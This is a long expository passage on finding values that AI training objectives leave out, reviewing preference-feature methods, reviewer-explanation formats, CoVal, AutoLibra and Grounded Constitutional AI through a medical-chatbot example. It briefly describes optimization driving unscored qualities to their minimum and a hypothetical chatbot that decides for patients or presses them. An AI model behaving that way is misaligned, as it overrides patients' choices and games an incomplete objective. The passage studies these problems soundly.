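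Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers drop any feature whose values don't reliably correlate with the second model's judgments. Across seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how well each feature predicts the choices:

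P(reviewer prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and the regression fits α, β and γ to the choices. A large positive β means reviewers tend to choose the answer with more of the quality, even after allowing for length. The researchers control for length because people often prefer longer answers, and many other qualities are correlated with length.

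A team looking for omitted values could add the differences in accuracy, completeness and clarity scores to the same equation as other controls. A feature that still predicted reviewers' choices would be a candidate omitted value, while one that stopped predicting them would probably reflect something the objective already measures.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of one dataset with a different embedding model, and again with a different random starting point, and got very similar features both times. The length of the list is more arbitrary. On one dataset, a set of 32 features yielded 24 distinct ones, while a set of 128 yielded 72.

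### Values on which the outputs never differ

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A dataset's measurable preferences are the qualities on which its paired answers differ. Its expressed preferences are the qualities that also predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair are equally bossy, collecting more labels won't show whether people mind bossiness.

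People with identical values could seem to care about different things in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, because the answers they chose between came from different sources. Both datasets asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values". These are fairly consistent in style and differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues or offer criticism.

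This limit is especially serious for high-scoring outputs, because the values that optimization has damaged most can be the hardest to infer. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimization drives every unscored attribute to its minimum. If that happened to the chatbot, all of its top answers would neglect the patient's say equally, so a reviewer's choices among them would not show whether the reviewer values it.

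Developers can restore some variety by adding answers from an earlier version of the system or from other models, or by requesting answers that reflect different values. The first two steps of the method need no labels, so a team can check whether its answers vary enough before paying reviewers. But the method can only find values on which the collected answers differ, while a reviewer who writes an explanation can complain about something missing from every answer.

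### How much of the choices the features capture

To see how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same kind of choices. They measured AUC, the probability that a method gives answer 1 a better chance of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings.

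The missing third could include omitted values that no feature represents. The method may also miss more than that third, because the reward model may not capture some of the same things. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. Applied to the chatbot, the method could easily miss that reviewers dislike answers with the wrong dose, even if it discovered that they dislike being told what to do.

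Another check used explanations that reviewers had written for some of the Community Alignment choices, since the method doesn't use those explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random features that weren't active in the pair. Because explanations often match unrelated features, the 27-point gap is more informative than the 60.4% match rate.

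The result suggests that reviewers often mention real differences between the answers and that the features capture many of them. It doesn't show that these features caused the choices, because a feature is active whenever the two answers differ on it, whether or not the reviewer cared. Suppose a reviewer preferred one answer for its warmth but wrote that it had useful bullet points. The explanation would still count as a match if only that answer had bullet points.

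The method also found more features that predicted choices than ICAI did. In the 2025 version of their paper, Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features or principles from each method on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. In a joint regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. The exception was a safety dataset, where eight of ICAI's principles and four of the newer method's features were significant in the joint regression. ICAI's principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics.

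### Preferences that an objective should not adopt

On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. ICAI had missed this preference. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs with the largest values of this feature, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. People had the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, where going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

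The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. A quality can thus strongly predict people's choices even when developers don't want to reward it. LMArena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, and someone who has asked for something harmful is a poor judge of whether the model should have refused.

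Even a strong, well-described feature can mislead about what people value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the reviewers placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. The reviewers apparently wanted answers to stay on topic. A developer who took the feature at face value would penalize every mention of the environment, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

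### Different principles that predict the same choices

Several principles can fit the same choices, as in the sustainability case, because qualities tend to occur together. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

Suppose reviewers of the chatbot's answers care whether the patient gets to decide, and choose accordingly 80% of the time. In 96 of 100 pairs, the same answer both leaves the decision to the patient and asks the patient a question. In the other four, one answer leaves the decision open and the other asks a question. A principle about decisions will match about 80% of the choices, and a principle about asking questions will match about 77.6%. Only the four remaining pairs can separate the two principles, and there is an 18% chance that those four will be tied or favor the wrong one. With 10,000 pairs, about 400 would separate them, which is enough. But if the two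 qualities always occurred together, more data would not help, and a developer might end up with a chatbot that asks patients how they are feeling but doesn't let them decide whether to have a biopsy.

Clifford and colleagues give a real example from PRISM. DeepSeek v3.1 inferred a constitution that led to correct predictions for 65.7% of new choices, and GPT-4o-mini inferred one that did so for 66.0%. The first has principles about understanding the user's concern and about personal relationships, while the second has principles about inviting the user to say more and about practical advice on managing cash flow. The researchers picked these two runs for their close results, so the example shows that such ties happen but not how often. The executors were also language models, and some of the similarity may come from preferences they already had.

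For the same reason, Findeis and colleagues warn that their method can't show which principles reviewers used. Their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a constitution. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026), a doctoral thesis published in August 2026, calls for datasets in which reviewers declare their own principles, so that researchers can compare these with the inferred ones.

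Some choices may not reflect any principle. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent reviewers from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A method that infers principles from choices will produce principles for choices like these too.

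If a principle predicts reviewers' choices, that is evidence for it, but it doesn't prove that the principle is why they chose as they did. To tell rival principles apart, developers need pairs of answers for which the principles predict different choices. They can create these pairs by editing one quality of an answer at a time. They can also ask reviewers for their reasons. Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), uses such reasons to derive its principles.

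## Collecting reviewers' explanations

How developers ask for reasons affects which reasons they get. Suppose a reviewer dislikes the prostate answer because it tells the man to book a biopsy. Given an empty text box, the reviewer may write that the answer "decides for the patient". If the form only has ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity, the reviewer may just lower the completeness rating, and the developers won't learn what was wrong.

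### Six formats

| Format | What it captures well | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Free text after a choice | Reasons nobody anticipated | Reasons the reviewer forgets or can't put into words |
| Inline comments on passages | The exact words a reviewer objects to | Anything missing from the answer |
| Edits | What the reviewer would have preferred | Why the reviewer made the change |
| Preset criteria to rate | Comparable ratings from every reviewer | Qualities missing from the list |
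| Reviewer-written criteria | New criteria, already close to the form of a rubric | How many other reviewers share them |
| Criteria stated before choosing | What people value before any answer sways them | Things people notice only when they see an answer |

Developers can combine these formats, and most of the projects described below did.

### How instructions steer free text

Free-text explanations can reveal an omitted value only if reviewers feel free to mention it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of answers in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. Reviewers first rated both answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, indicated how much better it was, and wrote a justification, typically about four sentences long. Under the guidelines, following the user's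 instructions was to matter most, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity.

The project produced 24,698 usable justifications. A language model classified 6,618 of them, one for each pair of answers. Of these, 90.1% discussed qualities close to the five that reviewers had just rated, while 5.9% discussed style, such as friendliness or empathy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers followed their guidance to focus on substance. But it also means the dataset is a poor place to look for omitted values. People who have just rated five qualities may explain their choice in those terms even if they made it for another reason.

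For its next dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia asked for longer written feedback. More than 7,000 people gave feedback on 81,642 answers. Each piece of feedback had to be 50 to 250 words long and begin by stating how helpful the answer was, on a scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. For a companion release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reviewers compared 40,476 pairs of answers and gave their reasons in 10 to 50 words, which is enough for a main complaint but leaves little room for a second one.

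All three HelpSteer projects kept feedback only from the three reviewers who agreed most with one another, and discarded cases where even those three differed widely. In early HelpSteer3 feedback, when one reviewer found an answer only slightly helpful and four others found it perfectly helpful, the lone reviewer tended to be mistaken. Dropping outliers makes sense for getting clean training data, but a lone reviewer may also be the only one who noticed that an answer left the patient no say in the decision. A team looking for omitted values should keep and read outliers' explanations, even if it leaves their ratings out of the training data.

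For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) instead told reviewers to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, usually among four answers, by 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Reviewers explained every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards. In the finished dataset, 44% of comparisons have an explanation. Each explanation concerns a single choice, so analysts can compare it with the answers the reviewer saw.

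Auditors checked samples of the explanations for quality. The project removed reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor ones, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI tools. Everyone had to write in English so that the explanations could be audited, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. Some reviewers may have simplified their reasons or left out ones they couldn't express well. The preset prompts excluded physical and mental health, so a company with a medical chatbot would need to collect its own explanations.

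### Comments on passages

Inline comments are more specific than a paragraph about the whole answer. A reviewer can highlight the instruction to book the biopsy this week and write "his decision, not yours". Editors and teachers already leave many comments like this on drafts, and *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning them into a rubric.

1. A language model reads the comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion describes when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from similar criteria, and some examples.
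2. The model uses the rubric to predict what a reviewer wrote about a given passage, and lists the criteria it relied on.
3. A second model compares the prediction with the real comment. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for how well the prediction captures the same concern at the same level of detail.
4. A model revises the rubric in light of the mismatches. It can add a missing concern, split a criterion that is too broad, or merge duplicates. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

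The researchers tested the rubrics on documents the method hadn't seen. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version, so most of the improvement came from the first draft.

These averages probably overstate how well the method would work with real reviewers. In seven of the tasks, a language model wrote the documents and the comments were based on existing criteria, which gave the method a definite rubric to recover. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43 on cybersecurity documents, came from one of these tasks. With comments from real reviews, scores rose from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The proposal gain is smaller than the usual variation between runs without a rubric.

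The method also receives the passage that each reviewer commented on, so the scores don't show whether a rubric can predict which passages people will object to. Inline comments are also poorly suited to omissions. If the prostate answer didn't tell the man to book a biopsy but also never asked what he wanted, the reviewer would have nothing obvious to highlight.

### Edits

An edit shows what a reviewer wanted instead. If the reviewer replaces "book the biopsy this week" with a question about how the man feels about having a biopsy, the developers have an example of a better answer. If the reviewer deletes the sentence, the reason could be its tone, its length or a medical disagreement, so developers should also ask for a reason.

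For HelpSteer3, one group of people wrote feedback on answers, and a separate group used it to edit 14,461 of them. At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors shortened answers because deleting text is easier than writing it.

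A team looking for omitted values wants each editor's own opinion, so it can let reviewers edit the answers they rejected. Reviewers would still be tempted to delete, though respecting the patient's choice may require adding something. The HelpSteer3 project also didn't edit answers that most reviewers had rated perfectly helpful, on the grounds that nobody could meaningfully improve them. It is worth asking reviewers to improve high-scoring outputs anyway, since even a well-liked answer may neglect something.

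### Criteria stated in advance

PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, includes opinions people gave both before and after seeing any answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked 1,500 people to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Participants also rated the importance of preset qualities, including factuality, safety, creativity and whether the AI reflects their values.

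Participants then held 8,011 conversations with language models. After each one, they rated seven of the preset qualities in the answer they had scored highest at the start, and indicated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. They also wrote open feedback about the whole conversation, averaging 29 words. The prompt for this feedback included a question useful for finding omitted values: "What (if anything) was missing?"

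The ratings given in advance were of limited use. On average, people rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, but these scores show little about what they would give up to get more of each. The ratings were only weakly correlated with the reasons people later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues note that the weak correlation could be partly due to the conversations, the models or the design of the task.

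A fixed list can also leave out things that matter. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared PRISM's ratings of answers with features of the answers' text. Length, formatting and refusal language weren't on the survey's list, but they were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the listed qualities. Open feedback was more informative, at least about length, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings and people who asked for longer ones gave it more.

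People also leave out some of what they care about when they write in their own words before seeing any answers. PRISM's opening statements average 40 words, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats them as "top of mind" preferences rather than exhaustive lists.

In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked participants to list their objectives for an important decision, and then to pick the objectives that mattered to them from a longer list. In three studies, participants had failed to list nearly half of the objectives they later picked. They considered the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed.

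If the same were true of the chatbot's reviewers, the number who mention a value would greatly understate how many care about it. Suppose 30% of reviewers write that the prostate answer decides for the patient. If only half of those who care about this think to mention it, then 60% of reviewers care about it. This estimate is rough, because some values come to mind more easily than others. Showing reviewers a list of values may instead produce an overcount, since people can tick an item merely because it sounds reasonable.

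Some prompts get people to write fuller lists without suggesting answers. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people came up with more objectives, of similar quality, after they were warned that their list was missing important ones and challenged to do better. Giving them broad categories of objectives also helped.

### CoVal, a dataset of criteria from the public

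OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) combined preset criteria with ones that participants wrote themselves. It drew on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which OpenAI had also used to revise parts of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Each participant saw up to 20 questions on sensitive subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

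For each question, participants ranked four possible answers. They then rated six preset criteria on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant an answer should meet the criterion, a negative one meant it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else rated these.

Language models then removed criteria that didn't follow the instructions (such as "I like this"), had little to do with the question, or were unclear. They also removed criteria that were hard to apply because they were contradictory or too subjective. About 15,000 criteria for 986 questions remained.

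Removing subjective criteria may discard values that are hard to articulate. A participant might write that the prostate answer "makes me feel like a case number". Nobody could reliably check answers against that criterion, but the participant may be trying to describe the same fault as "decides for the patient". OpenAI released full and condensed versions of the dataset, but both contain only criteria that survived the cleaning. Instead of removing a vague criterion, developers looking for omitted values could ask its writer which part of the answer prompted it.

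In the full version, the score of an answer depends on which criteria it meets:

contribution of a criterion = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

score = total contribution of the criteria met / highest achievable total

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly. If 16 people give a preset criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. One reviewer's strong preference can therefore count as much as the moderate support of 16 people. But a criterion contributes nothing if half of its raters give it 10 and the other half give it −10, even though they all care about it a great deal.

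The condensed version, CoVal-core, has at most four criteria per question. Language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the questions. The 982 raters included 297 people who hadn't taken part in the original survey. For each question, raters ranked three answers: the favorite from the original survey, a version of it that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

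When two of these answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more likely to prefer it when the gap in scores was larger. The researchers also averaged the raters' rankings into one crowd ranking per question. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. Agreement with the crowd is higher at least partly because averaging smooths out differences between individuals.

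The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so the many extra criteria in the full version added little to its predictions. They could still matter elsewhere, because all three answers to a question came from the same original and may hardly have differed on the less common criteria. The test also can't show whether the criteria are complete. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from values that no participant wrote down, but some surely comes from raters who want different things.

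Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the preset criteria may have influenced what people wrote. People who have just rated six criteria about evidence and balance may have trouble thinking of anything else, as may the HelpSteer2 reviewers, who had just rated five qualities. Asking people for their own criteria first would reduce this problem.

### Whether asking for reasons changes the judgment

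Reviewers who know they must explain a decision may decide differently. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. These students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with rankings by experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports*, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons were less likely to choose college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

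Wilson and Schooler propose that people think of reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, then adjust their preferences to fit. A reviewer of the chatbot might feel uneasy about an answer but accept it because every medical claim in it is correct and the unease is hard to justify. The data would then lack a rejection that could have revealed an omitted value.

Other evidence suggests that asking for reasons can improve judgments. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who had to copy a passage that supported their judgment gave more reliable answers, and experienced workers took hardly any longer.

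The tasks were quite different. A page's relevance to a search depends largely on what the page contains, so looking for a supporting passage makes people read more carefully. How much someone likes a jam depends on a taste that is hard to put into words. Reviewing the chatbot involves both kinds of judgment. Asking for reasons will probably help reviewers catch a wrong dose, but it could make them overlook an answer's cold tone.

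A sensible compromise is to record the decision before asking for the reason. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a version of this order in *PrivacyAlign*, a study of whether AI assistants share private information appropriately. Their 599 reviewers compared pairs of messages that an AI might send for a user. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive details or left out something important, chose the better one, and wrote a required explanation. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the information in the two messages and could revise their answers. The comparison did not judge what was appropriate.

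The resulting annotations made AI judges more consistent with each other. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For leaks, average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when the judges could see people's annotations of two other messages for the same task. The annotations included both labels and explanations, so we can't attribute the improvement to the explanations alone.

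The study also suggests that showing reviewers all the information the AI had would help them notice what is missing. Its reviewers didn't see all of it, so they mostly judged omissions by comparing the two messages. If both messages had left out the same important detail, reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

### A form for the medical chatbot

The company could use a form that starts with the decision and an open question, and puts anything that might suggest an answer after them. The table shows how one reviewer might fill it in for the prostate answer.

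| Step | What the form contains | The reviewer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Would you send this answer to the patient?" | No |
| 2 | "What led you to this decision?", with a separate box for each reason | "Decides for the patient"; "a bit cold" |
| 3 | "For each reason, highlight the words responsible or tick 'something is missing'." | Highlights the instruction to book the biopsy; ticks "something is missing" for coldness |
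| 4 | "Change as little as possible to make the answer acceptable." | Replaces the instruction with "Which of these options would you prefer?" |
| 5 | "People often leave out half of what matters to them. What else matters here?" | "He might want to talk to his family first" |
| 6 | A second answer, with "Does either answer have something important that the other lacks?" | "The second one asks what he is worried about" |
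| 7 | A list of qualities in random order, each rated for importance from −10 to 10 | Accuracy 10, leaving the decision to the patient 9, warmth 4, brevity 0 |
| 8 | "Would you make the same decision now?" | Yes |

The software hides the answer's score and source and saves each entry before showing the next step. Reviewers who accept an answer get the same form, except that step 4 asks for one improvement. The second answer in step 6 should come from a different model or an earlier version of the chatbot.

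Analysts should record the step at which each reason appeared. If many reviewers mention a value in step 2, they thought of it without prompting. If a value appears only in step 7, reviewers may have forgotten it earlier or may be agreeing with a suggestion that sounds reasonable. Analysts should also keep the decisions from both step 1 and step 8, since a reviewer who changes their mind may have caught a mistake or abandoned a sound first impression.

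Saving the decision first doesn't entirely solve the problem that Wilson and Schooler found, because after a few answers reviewers will expect step 2. To measure the effect, the company can randomly assign some reviewers to a version with only step 1. If these reviewers reject more of the answers that neglect the patient's say, having to give reasons is probably making the others too lenient.

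## Grouping explanations into candidate dimensions

The reviewers' completed forms give the company hundreds of short remarks, such as "decides for the patient", "bossy, and a bit cold" and "my father would have panicked". A grader can't score answers with remarks like these, so analysts first have to turn them into a short list of candidate dimensions, each with a name and a definition that a grader can apply to answers nobody has reviewed.

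### From remarks to groups

The analysts first split each explanation into its stated reasons. "Bossy, and a bit cold" contains two reasons, which should be kept separate because an answer can be bossy and warm ("Don't worry, we'll get through this. Book the biopsy today").

Each reason then needs to be matched to the part of the answer it refers to. "My father would have panicked" might refer to the word "cancer" in the opening line or to the instruction to book a biopsy this week. If the reviewer highlighted the instruction, the remark probably belongs with the complaints about pressure. If the reviewer highlighted nothing, marking the reason as unclear is better than guessing.

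Finally, the analysts group reasons about the same quality, both praise and criticism. For example, "asks what he wants", written about an accepted answer, belongs with "decides for the patient" because they describe opposite ends of one dimension.

Psychologists analyze interviews in much the same way. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) describes a method in which researchers read all the material and attach short labels, called codes, to passages. They sort the codes into candidate themes, check the themes against the passages, and then define and name them. A stated reason roughly corresponds to a coded passage, and a candidate dimension to a theme.

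Much of their advice also applies here. Analysts should include some surrounding text with each passage, allow a passage to have several codes, and keep remarks that contradict the main pattern. The passages within a theme should belong together, and the themes should be clearly distinct. A theme needs more work if an analyst can't describe its scope in a couple of sentences.

Braun and Clarke also object to the common claim that themes "emerge" from data, because it hides the analysts' choices. Two competent teams could group the same remarks differently. The company should therefore record which reasons support each candidate dimension, so others can challenge the grouping.

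### How AutoLibra does it

In *AutoLibra*, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) automated these steps for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They used 197 comments from people who had worked with agents in CoGym, a test environment for collaboration. For three other environments, five of the researchers wrote the feedback themselves, on 100 task records each. The environments were Sotopia, where agents pursue social goals in conversation, and WebArena and WebVoyager, where they use websites.

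A language model, GPT-4o, splits each comment into triples of the form (behavior, feedback, sign). One CoGym user liked a vacation plan but complained that the agent froze towards the end. This gives two triples:

- (the agent creates a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives, the itinerary is consistent, positive)
- (the agent stops responding near the end, it froze, negative)

The researchers first tried to group the triples by turning them into embeddings and running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The resulting groups mostly reflected the agents' tasks rather than their behavior. The chatbot's developers could likewise get one group about prostates and another about cholesterol, even though the complaint about bossiness applies to both.

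Zhu and colleagues therefore had another language model, o3-mini, do the grouping. They told it to combine only very similar behaviors, but not to limit a group to one website or character. It grouped praise for an agent that quickly wrote and ran a script with the complaint about freezing, since both concern responsiveness. Each group becomes a metric with a definition and lists of good and bad examples. Removing the examples lowered coverage, one of the researchers' measures of quality, by up to 30%.

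### Coverage and redundancy

To evaluate a set of metrics, a language model rates each task record on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. Each +1 or −1 rating is called a trait. For each stated reason, GPT-4o then looks for a matching trait with the same sign.

coverage = stated reasons with a matching trait / all stated reasons

redundancy = traits that match no stated reason / all traits

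Suppose the chatbot company has three candidate dimensions: leaving the decision to the patient, warmth, and honesty about uncertainty. The third comes from one reviewer's remark about an earlier answer. The table shows what reviewers wrote about three new answers and which traits the model found.

| Answer | Stated reasons | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Decides for the patient" (−); "cold" (−) | Decision −; warmth −; uncertainty − |
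| B | "Asks what she wants" (+) | Decision +; uncertainty − |
| C | "Kind" (+); "no number to call" (−) | Warmth +; uncertainty − |

Four of the five stated reasons have a matching trait, so coverage is 80%. Three of the seven traits match nothing that reviewers wrote, so redundancy is 43%. If the company drops honesty about uncertainty, coverage stays at 80% and redundancy falls to zero. By these measures, dropping it looks better, even though all three answers may have overstated how certain the test result was.

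Redundancy rises when two metrics duplicate each other, which is a fault, but also when a metric detects something reviewers care about but didn't mention. If reviewers mention each value only half the time, as roughly happened in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's studies, even a perfect set of metrics will have a redundancy of about 50%. Before dropping a metric, developers could show reviewers some of its unmatched traits and ask whether they agree that the traits are present and care about them.

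### Choosing the number of metrics

Zhu and colleagues generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each. They choose the least redundant set among those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best. They then repeat the search with sets up to two metrics larger or smaller than the chosen one until the results settle, normally within three rounds.

Coverage levelled off at six to ten metrics, depending on the environment. The best sets reached 60% coverage on Sotopia and 88% on WebArena and WebVoyager. The researchers attribute the low coverage on Sotopia to the variety of its tasks. Coverage was less than 5% worse on comments the researchers had held back, so the metrics generalized beyond the comments used to produce them.

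People also checked 40 cases of the language models' work for each step in each of five environments. They judged 95% of the triples, 92% of the ratings and 90% of the matches completely correct. The 92% for ratings suggests that most unmatched traits describe real behavior, but it isn't evidence that anyone cares about that behavior.

Nobody checked the grouping directly, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 reasons by hand. Zhu and colleagues treat the coverage and redundancy scores as indirect evidence that the grouping works, but this evidence is limited because vague groups can also have high coverage.

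### Adding metrics over time

New faults can appear as a system improves. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them. They began with four metrics, rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its scores, and then commented on 18 new attempts. The language model could add examples to existing metrics and create new ones, but could not change the old definitions.

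The first round added three metrics, and the second and third added one each. The last one was about how the agent deals with immovable objects. Coverage rose from 65% to 92%, while redundancy stayed between 47% and 59%. Fixed definitions let developers notice if an old fault returns. For example, if the chatbot stops deciding for patients, reviewers may start to complain that it "won't give a straight answer". The company would then need a new metric for helpful recommendations, and would still need the old one to check that the chatbot doesn't go back to deciding for patients.

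### Grounded Constitutional AI

Grounded Constitutional AI, from *Beyond Preferences*, adds reviewers' reasons to Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). An example from the HelpSteer2 dataset shows what can go wrong without those reasons. A user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer said it didn't speak "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The other said it didn't understand the two odd words and asked for more context.

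The reviewer preferred the second answer, explaining that its tone was considerate and that the other answer was a little snarky. The second answer is also longer and more detailed, so a model given only the choice might infer a preference for detail.

The method rewrites reasons like this as general principles and combines similar ones using hierarchical clustering. ICAI uses k-means, which needs the number of groups in advance. Too few groups would force unrelated principles together, and too many would leave duplicates. Hierarchical clustering doesn't need a preset number, but the researchers had to choose how similar two principles must be to share a group. Their threshold produced 622 groups.

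A language model then summarizes the five principles nearest the center of each group. When the researchers had it summarize whole groups, some summaries were long lists of details. Using only five principles avoids this, but an unusual principle at the edge of a group doesn't affect the summary.

To choose among the summaries, the method tests how well they predict reviewers' choices:

score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

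The added 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to ten pairs and right about all of them scores 10/19, or 53%, instead of 100%.

Fifty-one people compared a ten-principle constitution from this method with a ten-principle constitution from ICAI. Forty-one (80%) personally preferred this method's constitution, and 40 preferred it for governing AI behavior in the United States.

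The survey doesn't show how much the reasons helped, because only half of the new constitution came from them. The other half came from the opening statements in PRISM, a second dataset. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of PRISM's statements but only 2.5% of HelpSteer2's reasons, and words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% and 0.7%. Participants explained their preferences in 102 comments, and all 70 that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favored the new constitution. PRISM may therefore account for much of the new constitution's popularity. A cleaner test would leave out PRISM and compare two constitutions built from the same HelpSteer2 choices, one with the reasons and one without.

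The advantage also disappeared when another 50 people judged the principles one at a time. Average personal agreement was 4.4 out of 5 for the new principles and 4.6 for ICAI's, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Beyond Preferences* concludes that what matters is how principles work together. Another likely factor is that people agree with almost any sensible principle, and only notice that a list neglects safety when they see the whole list next to a better one.

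### Rare but serious complaints

Methods that favor frequent complaints can miss the most important ones. *System-Level Natural Language Feedback* (Yuan, Cho and Weston, 2024) used k-means to group users' comments about a chatbot that searches the internet, then merged some of the groups by hand. The largest group, in which users restated what they wanted, had 3,702 comments. The smallest had 137 (0.99%) and combined complaints about repetition with complaints about rudeness. The researchers derived three criteria for better answers, none of which addresses rudeness: using relevant search results, being concise and targeted, and sounding confident.

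AutoLibra's selection rule could have a similar effect. Suppose three of 300 stated reasons are that the medical chatbot kept pressing a frightened patient who had asked it to stop. Dropping the metric for this would lower coverage by one percentage point, which is within the permitted margin, and might reduce redundancy. In the Sotopia test, AutoLibra's metrics missed two dimensions that experts had included, relationships and social rules. The researchers say these dimensions capture rare kinds of behavior.

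*When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025), a study of educational data, notes that models trained to label text also tend to do well on common codes and neglect rare ones, including some that matter a great deal to researchers.

Frequency is a poor measure of importance in qualitative research too. Braun and Clarke describe a study of how 26 television talk shows portrayed lesbian and gay parents. Its six key themes each appeared in between two and 22 of the shows. The chatbot company could have someone rate how serious each stated reason is before grouping begins. A serious complaint would then stay on the list even if only one reviewer made it, and the company could look for more answers with the same fault.

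### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned about 7,700 comments from clinicians on AI-written medical notes into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A language model proposed 97 questions. Merging similar ones and removing those that didn't apply to every note left 50. The researchers then dropped ten that a language model couldn't apply reliably, and chose a final 25 that covered many different comments with little overlap.

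For comparison, a model wrote ten questions without seeing any comments. These covered 97.8% of the comments, nearly as many as the final checklist (98.8%). One of the questions was whether the note had a detailed plan for each problem, which could match many kinds of complaints.

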